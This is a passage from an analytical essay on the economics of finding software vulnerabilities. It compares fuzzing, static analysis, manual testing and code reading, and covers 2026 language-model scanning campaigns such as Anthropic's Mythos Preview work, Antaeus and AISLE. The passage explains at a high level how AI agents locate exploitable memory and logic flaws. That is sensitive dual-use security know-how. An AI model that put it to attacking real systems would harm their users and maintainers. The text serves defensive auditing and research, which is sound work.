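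Faults also cluster because a programmer who misunderstands something is likely to get it wrong more than once. Nearly all the untrusted-address errors that Engler and colleagues found in Linux were in device drivers, and a single function in one network driver had four of the same type. After finding one such fault, it makes sense for an auditor to read the rest of the file and anything copied from it. Clustering doesn't help an auditor find faults in a file with no history, or in a part of the system that has always worked well.

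### Visible failures

Fuzzing uses the program's own behaviour to decide where to look. As well as watching for crashes, a coverage-guided fuzzer such as afl, the tool that Hanno Böck used on OpenSSL, keeps track of which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. The auditor supplies a few sample inputs and usually rebuilds the program with extra instructions that record which branches it takes.
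2. The fuzzer picks an input and alters it, for example by changing some bits, deleting a section or joining it to part of another input.
3. It runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for triage.
4. If the input took the program somewhere new, the fuzzer adds it to the collection, so that later inputs can build on it.
5. It returns to the second step and continues until someone stops it.

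The fourth step makes a large difference. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with four particular bytes, and checks the bytes one at a time. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256⁴). A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input as soon as its first byte is right, because the program then goes on to the next check. The fuzzer can therefore find the bytes one at a time, which takes roughly 1,000 guesses if each guess changes the right byte (4 × 256). But if the program compares all four bytes in a single operation, a partly correct guess reaches no new code and the fuzzer loses this advantage.

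Fuzzing also requires code that the auditor can run. Engler and colleagues point out that most of an operating system's code consists of device drivers, and that a typical site has fewer than ten of the hundreds of devices those drivers support. Static analysis can examine the drivers for devices the site lacks, whereas a fuzzer would need the hardware or a realistic simulation of it.

Even when the fuzzer reaches the faulty code, it can miss a silent fault, as ordinary fuzzers did with Heartbleed. An auditor might test a medical records system by creating an account with the password "Passw0rd". If the system accepts it, its password rules are too weak, but a fuzzer can't distinguish this from any other successful request. Added checks, such as Böck's memory checker, expose some silent faults, but each check detects a particular kind that somebody has to think of in advance.

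### Four techniques on one system

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared four techniques on OpenMRS, which is written mainly in Java and JavaScript. Such comparisons are rare, partly because they take so much work. This one took four graduate students a combined 11 months full time and 20 months part time, plus the coursework of a large security class.

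Two of the techniques were manual, but neither involved reading source code. In systematic testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases based on a published security standard, and two people ran each one. In exploratory testing, 62 students spent three hours each trying to break into the system however they liked.

The other two techniques used automated tools. In one, two dynamic tools altered recorded requests to the running application and monitored the responses. These tools work like fuzzers, but apply a fixed set of security rules and do not use the source code. In the other, two static analysers scanned the source code. The researchers checked the results of all four techniques and merged duplicates, so that each vulnerability counted once.

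| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe | Found by no other technique | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

They found 1,033 vulnerabilities in total, of which 329 were more severe. The static tools found by far the most, but over 80% of those were less severe. Exploratory testing found the most severe ones and was especially good at finding injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands or scripts into the data the system handles. Systematic testing found relatively few but covered the widest range of types, probably because the standard made testers look at areas they might otherwise have ignored.

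The static tools also had a precision of 98%. The earlier study that Elder and colleagues were partly repeating had measured between 2% and 26% on three other medical records systems. The tools have probably improved, but the researchers also counted a report as correct if the weakness could contribute to a breach, even when they knew of no way to exploit it. Only 265 of one dynamic tool's 2,862 alerts were correct, and most of the false ones came from a single rule.

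The hourly rates are less reliable than the totals. They come from a separate exercise that used one different static tool and relied on student teams to report their own times. The researchers estimated that they found 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour themselves with static tools, at least 15 times the students' average. The earlier study also ranked the techniques differently, with exploratory testers finding at most 0.4 an hour and static tools finding 2.8 to 32.4. Exploratory testing may therefore have been the fastest technique only because inexperienced people were triaging the static tools' reports.

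A larger team would not necessarily keep finding new vulnerabilities at the rate of 2.22. The 62 exploratory testers spent about 186 hours on the main exercise and found 185 different vulnerabilities, or about one an hour. They submitted 484 reports, but some were wrong and many repeated what other students had already found.

### Relying on one method

The techniques overlapped on only about 30 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities. The static tools found just one that any of the other three techniques also found, an error page that revealed too much about the system. They missed the other 210 vulnerabilities that the testers and dynamic tools found.

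Part of the explanation is that the techniques are suited to different problems. Testers found 12 failures to log security events properly, and the tools found none. But the techniques also found different flaws within the same category. The static tools found 58 injection flaws and the other techniques found 126, with none in common. Even among the static tools, one analyser found all 58 of those flaws and the other found none, and the two had only ten vulnerabilities of any kind in common. Coverity's makers had also noticed in their business that a better tool seldom finds everything a worse one does.

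Some of this separation may come from how Elder and colleagues counted. A tester reports what happened on a page, while a static analyser points to a line of code, and it can be hard to tell whether both have the same cause. When the researchers weren't sure whether two reports described one vulnerability, they generally counted two. The real overlap could therefore be larger, but it would have to be much larger for any of these techniques to replace the others.

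A clean result from one technique is therefore weak evidence about what the others would find. If the OpenMRS developers had fixed everything the static tools reported, a second run might have found nothing, but the system would still have had 187 of the 329 more severe vulnerabilities. If they had relied on exploratory testing instead, 164 would have remained. These counts include only vulnerabilities that at least one technique found, so the true numbers were probably higher.

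The figures come from one Java application. The proportions would differ in a C program, where memory errors are much more common and fuzzers have more crashes to detect, but the reasons for the misses are not specific to Java. An auditor with time for a second technique will usually learn more from one that chooses where to look in a different way from the first. A second static analyser may add new rules, as it did here, but it still won't show how the system behaves in use. Another group of testers may try different attacks, but they will seldom reach code that runs only after an unusual error.

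## When does searching find more than reading for the same money?

A careful check costs more than a quick one, so an auditor on a fixed budget can afford fewer careful checks. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much more a careful test can cost before quick tests become better value. Neither of the testing methods they compare uses information about where the errors are. Code readers with a ranking have some idea where to look, and they inspect lines instead of inputs, so their case needs a separate calculation.

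### Random and systematic testing

Böhme and Paul divide all the inputs a program can receive into groups. Either every input in a group triggers the same error or none does, so one test is enough for the whole group. Their random tester picks any input with equal probability, so it may test the same group more than once. Each of its tests costs 1 unit. Their systematic tester first analyses the program to pick an input from an untested group, and each of its tests costs *c* units.

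"Confidence" in this model means the share of all inputs that lie in groups already tested. If a tester reaches 90% confidence without a failure, the program works for at least 90% of its inputs. This differs from a 90% chance that the program has no errors.

Suppose the inputs fall into 100 groups of equal size and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 80 units of time, the systematic tester has run 40 tests and covered 40% of the inputs. The random tester has run 80 and covered 55% on average, despite some repeats. At 160 units, both have covered 80%. After that, the random tester falls behind because most of its tests land in groups it has already tested.

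With *k* equal groups, the random tester covers about 1 − e^(−n/k) of the inputs in *n* tests and so needs about −*k* ln(1 − *x*) tests to reach confidence *x*. The systematic tester needs *xk* tests, which cost *xkc*. The two costs are equal when

c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

This is 2.0 at 80% confidence, 2.6 at 90% and 4.65 at 99%.

Real groups differ in size, but there is still a limit that holds for any mixture of sizes. Böhme and Paul derive it with calculus, and a shorter argument gives the same result:

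1. A group that holds a share *p* of the inputs is still untested after *n* random tests with a probability of at most e^(−np). It therefore adds at most *p*e^(−np) to the share of inputs the tester can expect to have missed.
2. Whatever the value of *p*, that amount is never more than 1/(e*n*), which it reaches when *p* = 1/*n*. All *k* groups together add at most *k*/(e*n*).
3. The random tester therefore needs at most *k*/(e(1 − *x*)) tests to bring the missed share down to 1 − *x*.
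4. The systematic tester pays *xkc* for the same confidence, which is more than the random tester pays if *c* is greater than 1/(e·*x*·(1 − *x*)).

At *x* = 0.9 the limit is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds to have any chance of reaching 90% confidence sooner. Even below that limit, systematic testing can take longer to get there, as it already does at 26 milliseconds per test when the groups are equal.

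The 2014 conference version, Böhme and Paul's *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, goes further and argues that random testing is generally more efficient beyond a certain program size, because larger programs take longer to analyse. But larger programs may also take longer to run, which would slow down random tests too, so the conclusion follows only if analysis slows down more than the tests do.

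### Starting with random tests and switching

Random tests are most productive at the beginning, so Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid that starts with random inputs. The tester records how long each new group takes to find, uses those times to predict the wait for the next one, and switches to systematic testing when the predicted wait exceeds *c*.

With equal groups, the switch from random to systematic testing comes when a share 1 − 1/*c* of them has been found. For 1,000 groups and *c* = 5, about 1,600 random tests find the first 800 groups, and systematic testing finds the remaining 200 at 5 units each. The total is about 2,600 units, compared with 5,000 for systematic testing alone and about 7,500 for random testing alone.

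A tester can't always tell whether a test has reached a new group, because a correct answer looks much the same whichever group it came from. The rule is easier to apply if testers define the groups by something they can observe, such as the path an input takes through the code.

### Very small groups

Böhme and Paul also ran 24,000 simulations of programs with 1,000 groups, 20 of which contained errors. They tried equal sizes, random sizes and two arrangements with a few large groups and many small ones. The hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. At 99% confidence, systematic testing could compete only if each test took at most 7 times as long as a random one. The general limit is about 37 times, because it covers the mixture of sizes least favourable to random testing, and none of the four arrangements was that unfavourable.

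Random testing did much worse in the most uneven arrangement, where most groups each held only about a millionth of the inputs. It found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one and still find as many errors in the same total time. If it took 10 times as long, the systematic tester would have visited all 1,000 groups in that time and found every error.

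The random tester would by then have covered more than 99% of the inputs, because a few large groups contained nearly all of them. A tester can therefore have high confidence while many errors remain undiscovered. This matters most for security, where a single rare input can be enough for an attacker, and one who plants a backdoor can make its trigger as rare as they like.

For a single target, the expected cost of finding a failing case is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success, according to *Towards Concolic Testing for Hybrid Systems* (2016). In an example from *Towards optimal concolic testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), one part of a small program runs only if two 32-bit numbers are equal. Random testing needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to meet that condition, but a constraint solver, a tool that works out which inputs satisfy a condition, finds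 a suitable pair easily. Another part runs only if the square of a number ends in 9. That condition is awkward for a solver, but random testing meets it in about five attempts.

A tester can choose part of an input at random and use a solver for the rest. In *Selective Concolic Testing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a program that checks whether *x*⁷ is at least 0 and whether *y* equals 0. A solver that handled both variables took 219 seconds to cover all four paths. Choosing *x* at random and solving only for *y* took one second. The best split is too hard to compute exactly for real programs, so they trained a model to predict which conditions will make the solver time out. On one set of numerical programs, their tool covered 36.89% more statements than Wang and colleagues' method.

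These later studies add some of the detail missing from the original model. Wang and colleagues object that Böhme and Paul treat systematic testing very abstractly and validate their algorithm only on simulated programs. Böhme and Paul acknowledge that no real technique works exactly like their systematic tester, since real techniques revisit some groups, miss others, and tend to cost more as the easy groups run out. These differences strengthen the case for random testing, but real random testers don't choose evenly among all inputs either.

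### An invented example for reading

The model doesn't apply directly to reading, because a reader can miss the fault in a line they read, whereas a test in a faulty group always fails. In an invented example, a system has 500,000 lines and 50 flaws, and readers cover 200 lines an hour and catch 60% of the flaws in the lines they read.

One full pass takes 2,500 hours and finds 30 flaws. Formal inspection would take much longer. The University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate* estimates about 40 person-years for a million lines, or 20 for a system of this size.

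Now suppose a ranking places 35 of the 50 flaws in the top tenth of the code. One pass over those 50,000 lines takes 250 hours and finds 21 flaws. Three independent passes take 750 hours and find 35 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 33 flaws. These three passes find slightly more flaws than the full pass in 30% of the time.

Whether searching finds more than reading for the same money depends on the ranking and the budget. The first row of this table shows what readers would find with no ranking if they read each line once until the money ran out. The other rows show what they would find by making repeated passes over the top-ranked tenth of the lines.

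| Flaws in the top tenth | Found in 250 hours | In 750 hours | In 2,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking used | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| 25 | 15 | 23 | 25 |
| 32 | 19 | 30 | 32 |
| 35 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
| 45 | 27 | 42 | 45 |

A ranking that puts 5 flaws in the top tenth is no better than chance. With 250 hours to spend, searching finds more than reading if the ranking is any better than that. With 750 hours, the ranking must put about 10 flaws in the top tenth for searching to match reading, and with 2,500 hours, about 30. A mediocre ranking can therefore be very useful to an auditor with little money but of little use to one who could afford to read everything.

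Thirty of the 50 flaws is 60%, the same as the readers' detection rate, because ten passes find practically everything in the top tenth, while one full pass finds 60% of everything. If readers caught 90% of flaws, the full pass would find 45 and ten passes over the top tenth would find at most 35. If they caught 20%, the full pass would find 10 and the ten passes would find 31. Rereading helps most when a single reading is unreliable, provided that the readers don't all miss the same flaws.

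The assumption that a tenth of the code holds 70% of the flaws is also optimistic. The best ranking that Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell tested put 83% of later faults in 20% of the files, but those files were long and held much more than 20% of the code.

The other 15 flaws are outside the top tenth, so rereading it cannot find them. An auditor with 2,500 hours would do better to stop after four passes there, which find 34 flaws in 1,000 hours, and spend the other 1,500 on two thirds of the remaining code, which would find about 6 more, for a total of 40. Böhme and Paul's hybrid works in much the same way, with the tester leaving a method once its next discovery would take too long.

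### Adding triage

Readers also report things that turn out not to be flaws. At Lucent, only 18% of the issues recorded at inspection meetings were true defects. At that precision, the full pass would produce 167 reports, 30 of them real. If each report takes an hour to check, the total time rises from 2,500 hours to 2,667.

If false reports are spread evenly over the code, three passes over the top tenth produce about 41 false reports and 33 real ones. The search then takes 824 hours in total, or 31% of the time needed for the full pass, so triage hardly changes the comparison. Reports are much more likely to be real where flaws are common. In one pass over the top tenth, 21 of about 35 reports would be real, compared with 9 of about 132 in the rest of the code.

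An automated search can have the opposite problem. Suppose an analyser finds the same 33 flaws and costs almost nothing to run. If its precision is 43%, like the checker for untrusted addresses that Engler and colleagues ran on Linux, an auditor can triage its reports in 77 hours. At 1%, the figure recalled for the first run of PREfix, the auditor would have 3,300 reports to check, and reading the whole system would be cheaper. The two methods cost the same when precision is about 1.2%.

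### The best reading speed

So far the readers' speed has been fixed at 200 lines an hour. Slower reading costs more but leaves fewer defects for testers or customers to find later, and those are more expensive to fix. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used the results of several hundred inspections and later tests to relate effort to effectiveness and recommend reading rates. McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, gives a formula for the rate that minimises the total cost:

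R* = √(D / (T·I·a))

*R** is the number of lines covered per hour of preparation. The other symbols, with McCann's example values, are:

- *D*, the total inspection labour for each hour of preparation, including the meeting (4);
- *T*, the extra hours a defect costs if it is found in testing instead of inspection (20 − 4 = 16);
- *I*, the number of defects per line (0.04);
- *a*, the share of defects lost for each additional line per hour (0.00075), which McCann writes as −*m*.

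The inspection labour per line is *D*/*R*, which falls as readers speed up. The extra labour caused by missed defects is *T*·*I*·*a*·*R*, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which with these values is at 91 lines an hour. Inspections at that speed find about 93% of the defects that anyone eventually discovers. Reading at 300 lines an hour would add about 42 hours to the total labour for each 600-line inspection.

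McCann developed the model from a Lockheed Martin project but published simulated data, because the real figures were confidential. The straight-line relation between speed and effectiveness may not hold elsewhere, and faster inspections may have differed from slower ones in other ways. But the formula shows how the best speed depends on the other quantities. For example, if missed defects become four times as costly, the best reading speed halves.

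McCann concludes that teams should inspect nearly all new code and most changes. This conclusion depends on his example having 40 defects per thousand lines. The invented system has one flaw per 10,000 lines, which is 400 times fewer. With McCann's other values, the formula gives a speed of 1,826 lines an hour, which is above the 1,333 at which his readers would find nothing. Inspecting the whole system would therefore take more time than it saved unless a missed flaw added much more than 16 hours of work.

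The formula also suggests a compromise between reading everything and reading only the top of a ranking, which is to read everything at different speeds. The top tenth of the invented system has 21 times as many flaws per line as the rest. If all the flaws are equally costly, readers should read that tenth about 4.6 (√21) times as slowly as the rest.

### When another pass is worth it

An auditor can decide on each further pass by comparing its cost per real flaw with the harm that one missed flaw would do. If readers cover *v* lines an hour, the code has *d* undiscovered flaws per line and readers catch a share *p* of them, each flaw takes 1/(*v*·*d*·*p*) hours to find. If checking a report takes *t* hours and the precision is *q*, triage adds *t*/*q*. The pass is worthwhile if the harm *H*, measured in hours of work, satisfies

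H > 1/(v·d·p) + t/q.

For a given reading speed, the decision comes down to ranking quality, detection rate, triage cost and the harm of a missed flaw. The ranking matters because it determines *d* in the code selected for reading. In the invented system, the possible passes cost the following, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Pass | Hours per real flaw, including triage |
|---|---|
| First over the top tenth | 14 |
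| Second over the top tenth | 32 |
| Third over the top tenth | 79 |
| Fourth over the top tenth | 197 |
| First over the rest | 265 |
| Fifth over the top tenth | 491 |

If a missed flaw would take 50 hours to fix later, the auditor should stop after two passes over the top tenth. If it would take 300 hours, the auditor should make four passes there and then read everything else once. The harm from a flaw like Heartbleed is far above any figure in the table.

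*H* is usually the hardest of the four to estimate, and it can vary within a system. A ranking by likelihood doesn't reflect this variation. If the flaws in the top tenth mostly affect page layout and those in the other nine tenths could expose patients' records, it may be right to read the nine tenths first, even though each flaw found there costs about 20 times as much.

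## Do language models make it affordable to read every line?

A person would need 2,500 hours to read the invented system's 500,000 lines once. A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, can process them in minutes or hours, usually for far less than a reader's wages. The researchers who ran the largest campaigns of 2026 still began by ranking the code, even though this speed and low price seem to remove the main reason for targeted search. They soon had more reports than anyone could check.

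### Anthropic's procedure

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could repair important programs first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's own researchers searched open-source code with it:

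1. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. The model scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet or handles logins might get 5.
3. The researchers start one agent per file, beginning with the highest scores. An agent is a model that can run commands and act on the results. Its instructions amount to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", plus the file to concentrate on.
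4. The agent reads code, forms guesses about what could be wrong and runs the program to test them. It finishes with either a statement that there is no bug or a report with steps to reproduce one.
5. A last agent receives each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes faults that are genuine but affect hardly anyone.

Assigning different files keeps the agents from reporting the same bug hundreds of times, much as human readers rediscover the easy flaws.

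The procedure is a targeted search because the scores decide which files come first. Even if the researchers went through the whole list and gave every file an agent, each agent would still choose what to read in its file, so this would not guarantee an exhaustive review of the lines.

### The price of one discovery

Carlini and colleagues ran the procedure about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and was in the code that tracks which data another computer has received. When an acknowledgement arrived, the code checked the end of the acknowledged range but not the start. That omission was harmless by itself, but the agent also found a second error that made it possible to crash the machine.

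The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. An auditor would have had to pay for the whole campaign, which also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, they cost an average of about $500 each.

Even the campaign's total is a poor guide to what it would cost to find the next such flaw. If the runs were all alike and only one found the flaw, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, finding one such flaw would cost between $3,600 and $800,000 on average. For comparison, $20,000 would pay a reviewer who charges $100 an hour to read 40,000 lines once.

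The group's campaign on FFmpeg shows more clearly what a model can add to older methods. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on this library, and researchers have written entire papers about fuzzing software of its kind. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture, using 65,535 to mean "no slice". But the program doesn't limit the number of slices, so in a frame with 65,536 of them, a real slice also gets that number.

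Real videos have a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer that alters ordinary files is very unlikely to build a frame with 65,536. Each extra slice mostly runs the same code as the one before, which gives the fuzzer little feedback that it is getting closer. A human reader had to connect the special meaning of 65,535, which dates from 2003, with the size of a counter defined separately. A revision in 2010 turned the weakness into a vulnerability.

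Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, but they write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since then. No one can be certain of that, since a person who found it might have kept quiet, but the flaw had remained in the code through 16 years of unusually heavy testing. The FFmpeg campaign took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities.

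### How much an agent reads

Neither campaign shows the model's recall, because nobody knows how many flaws OpenBSD and FFmpeg contain. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. They tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on models other than Mythos. Codex found 62% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 72%, and CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, found 14%. The agents' instructions named the type of vulnerability to look for, which gave them some help.

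Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 active projects or parts of projects whose problems they did not know in advance. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. A warning cost $2.93 from Codex and $1.77 from Claude Code. Because so many of Claude Code's warnings were false, it cost about $8.30 for each real problem, compared with about $3.70 for Codex, excluding triage. One specialised tool, LLMDFA, cost more than $24 per warning, and all its warnings were false.

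These precision figures depend on Codex, which judged whether each warning was real, including the warnings it had produced itself. The researchers checked 621 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

The agents cannot have read all the code. Models process text in tokens, fragments a few characters long, and a line of code usually takes about ten. The largest project, the login system Keycloak, has just over 6 million lines. Codex never used more than 6 million tokens of input on any project, even counting text it processed more than once, so it read at most about a tenth of Keycloak. The rest of the search relied on file names, text searches and the model's choices about what to open.

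The flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for the names of functions that reserve memory, but neither found one that the project had defined itself, so they missed a memory leak. When Li and colleagues supplied a complete list of such functions, recall for memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

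### Ranking millions of functions

A cheap model can rank code that would be too expensive to analyse closely. In *Needles at Scale*, Bommarito (2026) did this for 7,231,419 functions in Windows, whose source code is not public. He recovered the names of most functions from files that Microsoft publishes, then worked out which functions call which, how far each is from a point where outside data could enter, and whether it copies memory. He gave the model only a summary of these facts, and it estimated who could reach each function and how risky it was.

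Bommarito then kept only the functions that the model rated as high or critical risk, that it rated as reachable from the network or another program on the machine, and that called certain memory operations. This left about 22,000 functions, or 0.3% of the total.

Discarding 99.7% of the functions doesn't show that the ones the ranking keeps are more likely to contain flaws than a random selection. Bommarito doesn't claim to have found any flaws, and he leaves open whether the shortlist is better than an uninformed search. The shortlist also has known gaps, because he excluded nearly 1.7 million functions for having no public name, and the last filter removes any flaw that doesn't involve the chosen memory operations.

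In *Antaeus*, Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking against known logic vulnerabilities, which are flaws where the code runs as written but lets someone do what the project's rules forbid. They argue that a model exploring everything uses most of its budget on irrelevant code and can lose track of the important facts. An agent left to search by itself may never open the function that matters.

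Their system, Antaeus, first discards functions that show no sign of being relevant to security. A model ranks the rest using their names and the functions they call. Antaeus then gives a model each high-ranking function in turn, along with the code it depends on and a summary of what the whole project is for, who uses it and what it has to protect. The model must name each sensitive operation and state the conditions that would make it safe.

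The researchers tested Antaeus on 35 projects, each with one known flaw. The ranking reduced 186,859 functions to 6,112, counting a function twice if it was a candidate for both of the flaw types they studied, and kept every function that contained a known flaw. They compared Antaeus with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, working in different ways:

| Method | Known flaws found (of 35) | False reports | False reports per flaw |
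|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 1,732 | 87 |
| Opus 4.7 agent with the ranking | 13 | 1,060 | 82 |
| Opus 4.7, each function in isolation | 9 | 2,009 | 223 |
| Opus 4.8 agent with the ranking | 9 | 598 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 agent, unaided | 7 | 240 | 34 |
| Opus 4.7 agent, unaided | 5 | 410 | 82 |

Even with the ranking, the agents examined only some of the functions on it. They were also less consistent. In the table, a flaw counts as found if it turned up in any of three runs, but a single run of Antaeus found about 17 flaws on average, and a single run of the unaided Opus 4.8 agent found 4.

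Some of the reports counted as false may be real flaws that nobody has documented. Of the 35 known flaws, 28 came from an existing public dataset, so they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers added the other seven, which became public after the models' training data ended.

Antaeus cost about $530 in model fees, or $27 per flaw found. At the same price per function, applying it to all 186,859 functions would have cost about $16,000, which a company could easily afford. The ranking had discarded none of the known flaws, so reading the discarded functions would not have found any more of them. But if those functions produced false reports at the same rate, there would have been about 53,000 false reports, which would take one person 26 years to check at an hour each. The true rate may be lower for code that has little to do with security, but checking even a quarter of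 that number would cost far more than the model fees.

### Small models and the right function

Mythos Preview was expensive and few people could use it, so researchers soon asked whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that they often can. He was writing for AISLE, a company that sells an automated system for finding vulnerabilities. He gave eight small or cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system, told them that it handles data from the network, and asked them to assess it. Mythos had found a serious flaw in this function, and all eight models found it too, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight worked it out completely.

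Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied, in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, that finding a bug in a million lines is a different task from finding it in a few lines that somebody has already selected. Fort acknowledges that he did not test searching a whole project, but argues that a well-designed system can select the lines and that small models are cheap enough to run on everything.

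A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test three times with each of six models. The models found the flaw in the original code every time, but also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18 attempts. If a project had 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, a full scan at that rate would produce about 6,700 false reports. The repaired function probably looks more suspicious than most, but even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 100 false reports for one real flaw.

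AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later system in which cheap models scan every file and triage their own findings. Each file takes about 60 seconds and the system can process 100 at once, so it can scan a thousand-file project in about ten minutes on a laptop. This review is exhaustive at the level of files, and nobody has to tell the models where to look. But speed doesn't measure how many flaws the scan misses or how many of its reports are false.

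Results from Antaeus suggest that showing a model the right function is often not enough to find a logic flaw. Opus 4.7, a far larger model than those Fort tested, found only 9 of the 35 logic flaws when it saw each ranked function by itself. Logic flaws often depend on rules that the project enforces elsewhere, whereas Fort describes the FreeBSD flaw as a straightforward buffer overflow, which an attentive reader can recognise from the function alone. Small models may therefore be good value for faults that are visible in a few lines, which human reviewers also find easiest. For other faults, a person or a tool has to supply the right context as well as the right function, and Fort did much of this himself in his tests.

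### Faults that a tool can confirm

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. An agent that suspects one can write an input, run the program with AddressSanitizer and see whether it stops at an illegal memory access. If it does, the fault is real, even if the agent's reasoning was poor. Wrong guesses take some computing time, but a person doesn't have to review them. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all were real. They had not encountered a false positive in FFmpeg either.

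Logic errors have no such test. Armillotta and colleagues give an example from libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One of its functions changes how long the library waits for a reply from a virtual machine. Every line is correct, but the function never checks whether the caller has read-only access. If a read-only caller uses it, the setting changes and nothing crashes. To see the fault, an auditor must know that libvirt has read-only users, that changing this setting counts as writing, and that similar functions do make the check.

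Antaeus replaces the missing test with a comparison. If the model reports the same flaw in many similar operations in a project, Antaeus treats the pattern as intentional and discards the reports. This removed 25% of the false reports without losing any of the known flaws that the model had found. Like the rules that Engler and colleagues inferred from Linux, the comparison cannot detect a missing check if the developers left it out everywhere.

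A crash shows that a memory error is real, and establishing that takes up most of the time in triage, though somebody still has to judge how serious the error is. At 87 false reports per flaw and an hour per report, each logic flaw that Antaeus found would need about two working weeks of checking, compared with $27 in model fees.

### Twenty-one thousand unchecked reports

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number of projects at more than 1,000. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 281, possibly because it counts only projects with findings. These were the results at that date:

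| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 97 |

The later rows are not all subsets of the earlier ones. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports to maintainers without further review because the maintainers asked for them directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic concludes that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and repair them.

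The firms judged 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, which is excellent precision for a code audit, but that rate may not apply to the other 21,119 candidates. Echo, a software security company that compiled the figures for Help Net Security, thinks the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random selection. Anthropic's numbers support this. Reviewers had checked 1,752 (28%) of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated as high or critical severity, but only about 150 (less than 1%) of the nearly 17,000 with lower ratings.

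Those 150 or so proved real about as often as the others, but they too may have been the most convincing of their group. If only half of the unreviewed candidates are real, the precision of the whole collection is 53%. Anthropic could estimate the precision of the unreviewed candidates to within about seven percentage points by having reviewers check only 200 of them, chosen at random. It instead applies the results of its reviewed cases to all 6,202 candidates rated serious, and estimates that nearly 3,900 are both real and serious.

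The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its detection. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of the high and critical findings as real but lowered 493 of them to medium or below, so exact agreement in that group was at most 69%. Help Net Security reported that the model had rated eight of 27 findings with public identifiers as critical, and that independent scorers and maintainers kept that rating for only one. To exploit the flaw in Temporal Server, a tool for running business processes, an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, and the maintainers rated the flaw as low. Source code often doesn't show how people deploy a program or who holds its credentials, so triage can require knowledge that only the maintainers have.

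Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic also reports Cloudflare's opinion that Mythos has a better false-positive rate than human testers, but gives no rate. Its strongest evidence comes from maintainers who acted on the findings, such as Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic says it does so because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. As a partial safeguard, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their documents so that they can later prove what they had already found, although readers cannot use these to check how many other reports were wrong.

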